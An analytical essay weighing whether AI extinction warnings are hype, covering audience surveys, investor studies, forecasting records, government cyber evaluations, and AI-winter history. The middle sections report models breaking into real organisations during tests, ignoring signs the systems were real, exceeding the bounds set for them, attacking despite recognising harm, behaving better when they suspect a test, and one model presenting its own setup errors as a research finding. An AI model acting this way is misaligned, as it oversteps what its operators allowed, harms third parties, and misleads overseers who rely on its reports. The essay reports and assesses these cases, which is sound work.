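Warnings can distract people only if they take them in. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

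The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from about 50% to about 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time or may have been easier to impress, but ten experts are too few to show which.

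The study has no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The audience was self-selected, and some may have felt they ought to look convinced, although the poll was anonymous. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the numbers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the general public would react. They also can't show whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, because nobody asked the audience about bias, jobs or surveillance.

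Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who want AI regulation have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if extinction worries them most.

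### Whether warnings bring in money

No published study seems to have measured whether extinction warnings increase investment in AI companies or sales of their products, which is the central causal step in the claim that the warnings serve as marketing. Luccioni and LaCroix call the warnings "sophisticated marketing hype", but they base this on the companies' interests and don't measure any effect on buyers.

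*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) is the closest study of investors. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed, then checked whether shares that respond to each kind of news earn different returns. Only the news series labelled misinformation had a reliable effect, and its peaks mostly followed news about AI laws. The newspaper did publish stories about extinction, but the sorting method didn't find enough of a pattern to give any weight to the category that would include an AI takeover.

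*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured share prices around the release of new AI models. When a leading developer released a model, the shares most exposed to AI gained up to about 3.5% more than the least exposed. The difference was about 2% when other developers released one. Investors evidently respond to new products. A researcher could use the same method to test whether they respond to prominent warnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they gave most of theirs, so the study would have to use the share prices of firms like Nvidia and Microsoft.

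Companies' reports to investors cannot replace such a test. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of American companies mentioning AI risks in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But the companies mostly meant lawsuits and competition, and their reports don't show how investors reacted.

Responses to the Doomsday packet offer limited evidence on whether extinction warnings help sell AI to customers. If they do, reading the packet should have made people expect more of AI at work. Hou and colleagues asked participants whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would prefer AI to human doctors and teachers, and whether it would replace experts. Taken together, the answers hardly changed after people read the packet, and the data fit no change about seven times better than a change. The participants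 were ordinary Americans, though, and venture capitalists might respond differently.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by showing investors three versions of a business plan, given out at random. The first would describe only the product. The second would add that later models will be extraordinarily powerful, and the third would add that they may be powerful enough to cause human extinction. Without the second version, nobody could tell whether investors were attracted by the danger or just by the promise of power. To give investors a stake in their answers, the researchers could promise to introduce each of them to real startups like the ones they valued most.

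The number of investors needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where *s* is how much valuations of the same plan usually vary and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If valuations typically vary by 50% and the researchers want to detect a difference of 10% (both invented figures), they need about 400 investors for each version, or 1,200 in total. They could manage with fewer if each investor valued several plans.

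If investors paid most for the third version, the extinction warnings themselves would be helping companies raise money. If they paid equally for the second and third but less for the first, companies could leave out extinction and raise just as much. If they paid least for the third, the warnings would be costing companies money.

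## Checking both sides' claims against what AI systems have done

Both sides have made predictions about AI, and some can now be checked. Several sceptics badly underestimated AI, while people who warn about it have often named dates that passed without a catastrophe. The record so far provides plenty of evidence on whether AI is capable, some on whether it is hard to control, and hardly any on whether it could cause extinction.

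### What sceptics said AI could not do

In a 2020 paper, five years before *The AI Con*, Bender and Alexander Koller made the unusually testable claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and it couldn't finish the sum. They thought no pure language model could do this. OpenAI announced GPT-3 the same year, and after seeing a few examples it got almost every two-digit addition right.

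The table sets this claim beside others that someone could check, at least in part.

| Who and when | Claim | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | No pure language model can add three and five | GPT-3 could, the same year |
| Larson, 2021 | More examples won't teach machines to guess at explanations | Doubtful: models find routes into computer networks that nobody planted |
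| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | No computer will ever have general intelligence | Not refuted, but the best models now do many kinds of expert work |
| Marcus, 2022 | In 2029, AI still won't be able to turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Open, but AI has produced very long proofs in that form |
| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | ChatGPT is "souped-up autocomplete" | Hard to reconcile with new mathematical proofs |
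| Doctorow, June 2026 | More chips and data won't make a superintelligence | Not refuted, since nobody has built one |

The mathematics is especially hard to reconcile with the autocomplete account. Fluent text may lead people to imagine a mind, but fluency doesn't help a proof pass a computer check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Bender and Hanna could still say that Claude doesn't understand the proof. If they are right, a system that lacks understanding can still solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, so its lack of understanding is not very reassuring.

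Doctorow published his line about the horse and the locomotive five months before that proof. He can fairly say that Claude is not a superintelligence, that Alpöge guided much of the work, and that some of the progress came from new training methods, not just more chips and data. But the last point is a poor reason to expect progress to stop, because companies can keep looking for new methods.

Doctorow's forecasts about money are harder to judge. In April 2024, he wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that AI faced a "coming trough of disillusionment" and that the servers would shut down unless companies found high-value uses. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. That suggests customers found some valuable uses, but it doesn't show that the business is profitable, and the bubble could still burst.

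#### Paid work and Epoch's staff standard

The Remote Labor Index is closer to Doctorow's main subject, whether AI can do people's jobs. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3% in November 2026. The claim that AI couldn't do this work was therefore nearly right in 2025, but wrong for about two in five of these projects a year later.

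Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are more favourable to the sceptics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two highest-scoring models met 65% of the requirements. If GPT-6 Astra were an employee, it would have had to redo one experiment, because it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

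In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 did best, at 82%. Epoch had meanwhile dropped the task of making basic charts because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

These results are compatible with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because models do best when a task is clearly defined and someone can check the answer. Their ability also varies among such tasks. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed a rival in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, using a definition that leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. A sceptic can therefore still argue that AI lacks judgment,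 but not that it only imitates what people have already written.

### Forecasts that AI would arrive sooner

People who warn about AI have also made predictions that failed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without it. He also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and that forecast is still open. Musk wrote in 2014 that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The United States still employs 32,000 radiologists, the figure Doctorow uses in his calculation.

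*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent forecast, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Humanity dies out in one of its two endings. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers probably missed the difference because the title mentions only 2027.

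Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion.

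Lifland and Kokotajlo reached the figure of 65% by averaging the predictions by category, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%.

A slower pace delays everything in the scenario. The takeoff to superintelligence was supposed to begin about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and end after about 33. At 65% of the speed, the dates become

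21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months (late 2027)

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months (mid-2029)

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In November they made a much larger change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. If the causes multiply together, AI's share is

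2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress that much only five months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

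So these forecasters first expected progress too soon, then were surprised by how fast it came. METR's estimate covers one company and mainly well-defined tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so it's reasonable to give the new dates a wide margin of error. Ball's claim that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong is fair about many of the dates, but it leaves out how often sceptics were wrong in the other direction.

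Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical prediction about AI's powers of persuasion has held up better. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

### Two models held back as dangerous

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation, but said it wasn't sure that this was the right decision. It didn't claim that GPT-2 could cause extinction. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work and spreading fear.

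OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already built a copy in August, so the caution achieved little, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. But people later used better models to produce enormous quantities of spam and fake text, so OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about how the technology would develop. Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the timing, because OpenAI created a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and Microsoft invested that July, although OpenAI gave GPT-2 away rather than selling it.

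On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Naureckas (2026) quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who called "too dangerous to release" a move the industry "has pulled before". Quanta Magazine (2026) similarly described scary stories in system cards, the documents in which companies report a new model's abilities and failures, as perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy".

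In Quanta's example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a story about the model deceiving a person, but left out the prompts and interventions from the humans running the test. A reader would naturally think the model had acted more independently than it had. This shows that a company's alarming report can be misleading, although it doesn't show that OpenAI left out the details to sell anything.

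Outsiders could test Anthropic's claim about Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

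The institute cautioned that the network was small and weakly defended, that nobody was trying to stop the attack, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but not a claim that it could break into any well-defended company.

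OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the company network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos then completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could easily be luck, but completing the industrial simulation at all was new.

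The institute built harder tests. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That result would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were much below 75%.

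Once again there were no active defenders. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", so even professional testers underestimated the models.

The comparison with GPT-2 fails on the main point because independent tests confirmed that Mythos was a large advance. Anthropic may still have enjoyed the publicity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September with stronger safeguards, although its *Safety overview* says that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Whether a model is too dangerous to release depends partly on how well its safeguards work, which tests with the safeguards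 switched off can't measure.

### Models that entered real systems

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. The models found signs that the systems were real but discounted those signs and carried on. Anthropic judged this reckless, though in these four cases it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

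The British institute had a similar problem in a test that began on July 25. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems they should leave alone. The institute had given the models live internet access and turned off safeguards that normally block hacking. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab.

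The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames people for the Hugging Face incident. According to Ball, she points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left a route to the internet open. She also says staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. In her view, OpenAI lacked proper security, and the model was not out of control.

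Mitchell is right about the security, and "gone rogue" is a misleading phrase for a system that was doing a hacking task. But her explanation leaves out the system's own behavior. If a company mistakenly gives an employee a master key, the company is careless, but it also matters whether the employee enters rooms marked private. Being able to switch a system off helps only if someone notices in time, and a company that runs thousands of agents at once can't have a person watching each one.

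The institute later replayed one of its incidents with a Claude model. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often described such an attack as harmful, so its ability to identify the harm apparently didn't reliably change what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the situation as a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real situations.

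These cases support one step of the extinction argument, that a system trained to complete tasks may work around restrictions its operators care about. They don't support the more frightening steps, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, not trying to gain lasting power, and their operators regained control. In August, OpenAI announced stricter isolation rules and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. The reason it gave was the hacking abilities of Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The stricter isolation is much like the limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to impose, but it is less reassuring that OpenAI announced it only after its models had broken into another company.

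### A paper that found no evidence for the extinction argument

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 30, 2025), El Louadi of the University of Tunis compares the extinction argument with AI's record from 2023 to 2025. He argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement by AI, independent strategic awareness or a deadly alignment failure. He concludes that scholars should put a low probability on catastrophe in the near term.

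His main evidence against an intelligence explosion is a graph of AI progress from 2012 to 2025, in which the line never bends upwards. He calculated how much models should have improved from the growth in computing power, rather than plotting measured results. The formula he used, called a scaling law, assumes that improvement follows computing power smoothly, so the line could not have bent even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

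A second graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores were approaching the 100% maximum, so the smaller gains don't necessarily show diminishing returns. A model that improves from 80% to 90% halves its mistakes, and so does one that improves from 90% to 95%, though the second gains only half as many points.

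Some of the sourcing is poor too. El Louadi says that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen "by orders of magnitude" each year, but gives no figures or source. He quotes a review by "McKenzie et al." that isn't in his reference list. He also argues that chatbots' flattery is evidence against the extinction argument because it shows deference to people. But developers wanted honest answers, so the flattery is a small example of training producing the wrong goal.

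El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But the theory predicts an explosion only after AI becomes good at AI research, and no system was close to that for most of the period. The absence of an explosion in those years is therefore not evidence against the theory.

METR's estimate has since weakened El Louadi's claim that people control every source of progress, because AI now seems to be causing much of the acceleration at Anthropic. But his strictest claim still holds, because people still direct the research and no AI has repeatedly redesigned itself without them. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, or an AI failure that threatened humanity's survival. He admits that his data stop in 2025 and don't rule out later acceleration, and he is right to separate observed harms from expected ones.

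The trouble is that he uses that distinction to ask for concrete, replicable evidence of the dangerous abilities and failures before anyone gives catastrophe more than a low probability. Researchers can provide that evidence for hacking or deception, but not for extinction. They have to judge its probability from smaller failures and from arguments about what more capable systems would do.

### From capability to extinction

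When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. It's a fair question, because breaking into a company is very far from killing everyone, and Coxon's example covers only the early part of how AI could do that.

One way to see what is missing is to divide the risk into three parts:

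risk = *c* × *u* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that AI becomes capable enough to defeat people's attempts to stop it, *u* is the chance that people lose control of it if it does, and *e* is the chance that everyone dies if they lose control. To take invented numbers, suppose a sceptic starts with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and a worried person with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each set gives a risk of 0.4% for the sceptic and 5% for the worried person. If the events of 2026 persuade both of them to raise *c* to 0.8, those risks rise to 1.6% and 20%. The worried person's estimate is still 12.5 times the sceptic's, even though they agree about the new evidence.

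Anyone whose low estimate depended on AI being autocomplete should raise it a good deal. The incidents also justify raising *u* a little, but not much, since they were tests with safeguards off and people regained control. Hardly anything in the record bears on *e*. Most of the evidence concerns work on a computer, and an AI that needs people to run its power stations and repair its data centers would have a practical reason to keep some of them alive. This suggests extinction would be harder to bring about than a takeover, at least until machines can do the physical work. It is much weaker evidence that people would stay in charge, and a permanent loss of control is also an existential catastrophe.

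## AI winters and earlier disputes over hype

AI researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and their funders have lost patience more than once. Critics often cite this history to argue that extinction warnings are hype. In Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone's Buying It*, an excerpt from *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that the field's founders won Cold War defence money with "huge claims with little to no empirical support", and that today's boosters use the same methods on investors. They are right that the founders exaggerated. There is also a well-documented case of officials using fear of Japan, rather than fear of the machines, to get money for AI.

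### Promises of the 1950s and 1960s

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It ran on a $2 million IBM computer, and after about fifty attempts it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The program simulated a perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that adjusts its connections when it gives a wrong answer. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper also reported that a first machine that could read and write was expected to take about a year and cost $100,000.

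In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. Even on a generous reading, the theorem took until 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts Simon's 1960 prediction that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation, which they still can't do.

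Haigh doesn't think military funding sets AI apart. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research funding in the 1950s, and AI's share was small beside projects such as air defence. He regards the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. His view is compatible with Bender and Hanna's account, but it suggests that the founders were enthusiasts who believed their own forecasts. Simon made the chess prediction in a speech to other researchers, where a failed forecast would embarrass him, not in a grant application.

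### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked these forecasts in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and expanded his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Mortimer Taube, an expert on organising information, had already accused AI researchers of exaggeration in a 1961 book, but Dreyfus's became the best known book of this kind.

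Dreyfus thought AI researchers were making the same mistake as the alchemists, who got real results from their experiments and took them as a sign that they would soon turn lead into gold. The researchers had quick success with simple problems and assumed that harder ones would need only more work of the same kind. He compared this to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus argued that the researchers' optimism depended on four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind processes information by following rules, that people can write down all knowledge as rules, and that the world consists of separate facts. He replied that people rely on their bodies, their needs and a sense of the whole situation. A strong chess player, for example, sees without checking every move that one corner of the board matters. A computer given a rule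 for deciding what matters needs another rule for deciding when to apply the first, and so on without end.

AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism badly. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in 1968 with a long memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus had pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten an early chess program, so his opponents were delighted in 1967 when an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said no computer would beat him. Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled being the only member of the AI community who would eat lunch with Dreyfus in public.

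Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticized. Researchers who tried to write common sense as rules made very slow progress. According to Haigh, the field's shift in the 1970s from methods of reasoning to ways of representing knowledge was partly a response to Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. But in 1965 Dreyfus also listed understanding everyday language among the tasks that digital computers couldn't master. Language models, which run on digital computers and have no bodies, now do much of this.

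Dreyfus's defenders can say that he meant computers following explicit rules, and that nobody writes such rules for a language model. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that this objection doesn't apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without sharing human needs and bodies. That doubt hasn't held up well for language either. He had found a serious flaw in one method and drawn a conclusion about machines in general, much as Larson did fifty years later in his argument about abduction.

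### Reports that cut funding

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Their leader thought that useful machine translation might be three to five years away. The American government spent about $20 million on this research over the next decade, then asked a committee of seven scientists, known as ALPAC, to assess the results. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators. After the report, American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared.

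The better-known British case is less clear. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a report on AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but not the attempt to join them in a general science of intelligent machines. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 choices at each step and must look ten steps ahead, it faces

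30¹⁰ ≈ 590 trillion

sequences. A program that solves a toy problem by searching through the possibilities may therefore be useless on a real one.

Lighthill's report is usually said to have ended support for AI at most British universities and helped start a worldwide AI winter. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's controversial laboratory at Edinburgh, and that its wider effect is unclear. Congress was also restricting the Pentagon to research with a military use, which hurt the few American laboratories that depended on Pentagon funding. But membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, so the winter was probably confined to a few prominent places.

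If Haigh is right, Lighthill's sponsors had a motive for wanting a gloomy report. The combinatorial explosion was a real problem anyway.

AI researchers also criticized their own field. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then assumed the code did what the names implied. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. This is also a good test for extinction warnings, and it resembles Seymour's complaint about the word "goal". The Hugging Face incident passes it, because the models broke into another company's systems whatever we call the process that led them to do it.

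### Fear of Japan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Two years later Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it responded. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, they expected the new machines to change work as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and the country that built them first to become the leading economic and strategic power. In the newspaper review *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Birss called the book "a call to arms". That description also fits Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1984 magazine article, *The fifth generation*, which begins with Sun Tzu on the use of knowledge in war.

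Feigenbaum had much to gain. He was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had long funded his work, and he had co-founded companies that sold expert systems. He told a congressional committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and "the manifest destiny of computing", and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the Japanese challenge. Two of his companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts from the DARPA programme that followed.

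John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was unimpressed. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he reported that the project had only about 40 engineers, on loan from Japanese computer companies for three years. When he visited and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that nobody was. He complained that Western computer scientists were using "apocalyptic language" to spur on their governments, as if only one country's computer industry could survive. In his notes for the review, he wrote that journalists hold a reader's attention best if they "threaten him with death".

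#### How DARPA used the threat

The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs its history from documents and interviews. The initiative began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had left computer science underfunded, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In the autumn of 1981, just as Japan announced its plans, he asked his director, Robert Cooper, for much more money.

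The table follows their case for the programme over the next two years.

| Date | Step | Main reason given | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1981 | Kahn approaches Cooper | The technology is ready and industry should use it | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| September 1982 | Kahn's first written plan | Japan wants to lead the world in computing by the 1990s | $648–730 million |
| May 1983 | Kahn's second plan | Military needs, with the Soviet Union as the rival | $689 million for the first phase |
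| 1983 | Cooper lobbies Congress | Japan again | About $600 million for the first phase |

The stated threat changed from Japan to the Soviet Union and back while the price hardly changed, so Kahn evidently knew what he wanted to fund before anyone chose a threat to justify it.

Cooper did not believe in the Japanese threat. He and Kahn visited Japan and decided that it was far behind the United States and following the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it.

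It worked. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Congress approved the programme that December, and by 1993 it had cost $1,000,417,775.68.

#### How much of the money came from fear

Kahn's proposal came before *The Fifth Generation*, so the book can't have caused it. Roland and Shiman name four causes: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Ronald Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese project, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess what would have happened if any one of these had been missing. Reagan was increasing military spending anyway, and Cooper also won over the armed services with promises of a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing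 battles.

The European response suggests that fear of Japan made a real difference. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, worth about £350 million, and the European Community started ESPRIT. Reagan's military build-up doesn't explain either programme. Ten years after the Lighthill report, the British government was funding AI again, partly under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which carried less stigma.

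Fear made Congress readier to agree to what DARPA asked for, though it probably didn't decide what DARPA requested. The fear was badly exaggerated. Japan ended its project in 1992 after spending about $400 million without producing the reasoning machines. By then, America's lead in AI had grown.

Cooper, an official, admitted that he privately thought a danger was small while publicly using it to raise money. His admission is the kind of evidence that would support the strong form of the sales claim. Nobody has found a similar admission about extinction from the head of an AI company, and the private evidence so far mostly suggests the opposite. Coxon reports that executives sound more worried in private than in public. But Cooper confessed only after the money was safe, so the lack of a confession today is weak evidence against the claim.

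At a conference in 1985, one participant declared the programme a success because "we've got the money". The programme's work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its goals, and supporters said that software for planning military transport during the 1991 Gulf War repaid all the AI spending. But the robot vehicle never became what DARPA had promised, and nothing came close to machine intelligence. DARPA moved the effort to faster computers for scientific calculation and never accounted to Congress for the change.

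### The collapse of expert systems

While the US government was funding machine intelligence, companies were buying expert systems. The most famous, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed for each customer's order. It started with 480 rules. DEC said it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. By 1985 private investment was about $1 billion a year, according to an estimate cited in Senator (2026), *Implications for AI Research*.

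*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He imagined that within five years Strategic Computing would fail, Japan would give up, every AI startup would go bankrupt, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He said some people called this the "AI winter", a name borrowed from the nuclear winter that might follow a nuclear war.

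Much of the scenario happened, although McDermott had thought it unlikely. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its robot vehicle. Ordinary workstations overtook the expensive computers that companies had built specially for AI. Expert systems were unreliable on any case their rules didn't quite cover, and someone had to keep the rules up to date. These systems were meant to save on experts, but by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own.

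Senator adds that expert systems often did only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed diseases, for example, saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI today, and the 1980s are good evidence for it. The useful parts of the technology survived inside databases and other business software, where nobody called them AI. Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the period's AI companies *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

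### Theories of hype

Since the 1990s, sociologists such as Harro van Lente have studied how promises about technology attract money and allies, a field known as the sociology of expectations. A researcher promises something, and a funder who believes it pays for the work and sets milestones that turn the promise into a duty. Other companies and governments join because they don't want to be left behind, which makes the promise look more credible. Strategic Computing developed in much this way. Cooper turned Kahn's general hopes into products with deadlines, and engineers then had to build them.

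The theory explains how promises spread, whether or not they are true. Moore's law began as a forecast, and chip companies helped make it come true by using it as a planning target.

Vague promises tend to last longest. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts technologies that have broad, loosely defined uses with ones like insulin. Everyone can see if insulin doesn't work, but promoters of a vaguer technology can change what they are promising. He uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them yet, and thinks AGI is the leading example. This is a fair complaint about an undefined AGI at an unstated date, but it fits Amodei's warning about the internet poorly because he gave a timeframe of six to twelve months. Every long-range forecast is also hard to check, including good ones about the climate in 2100.

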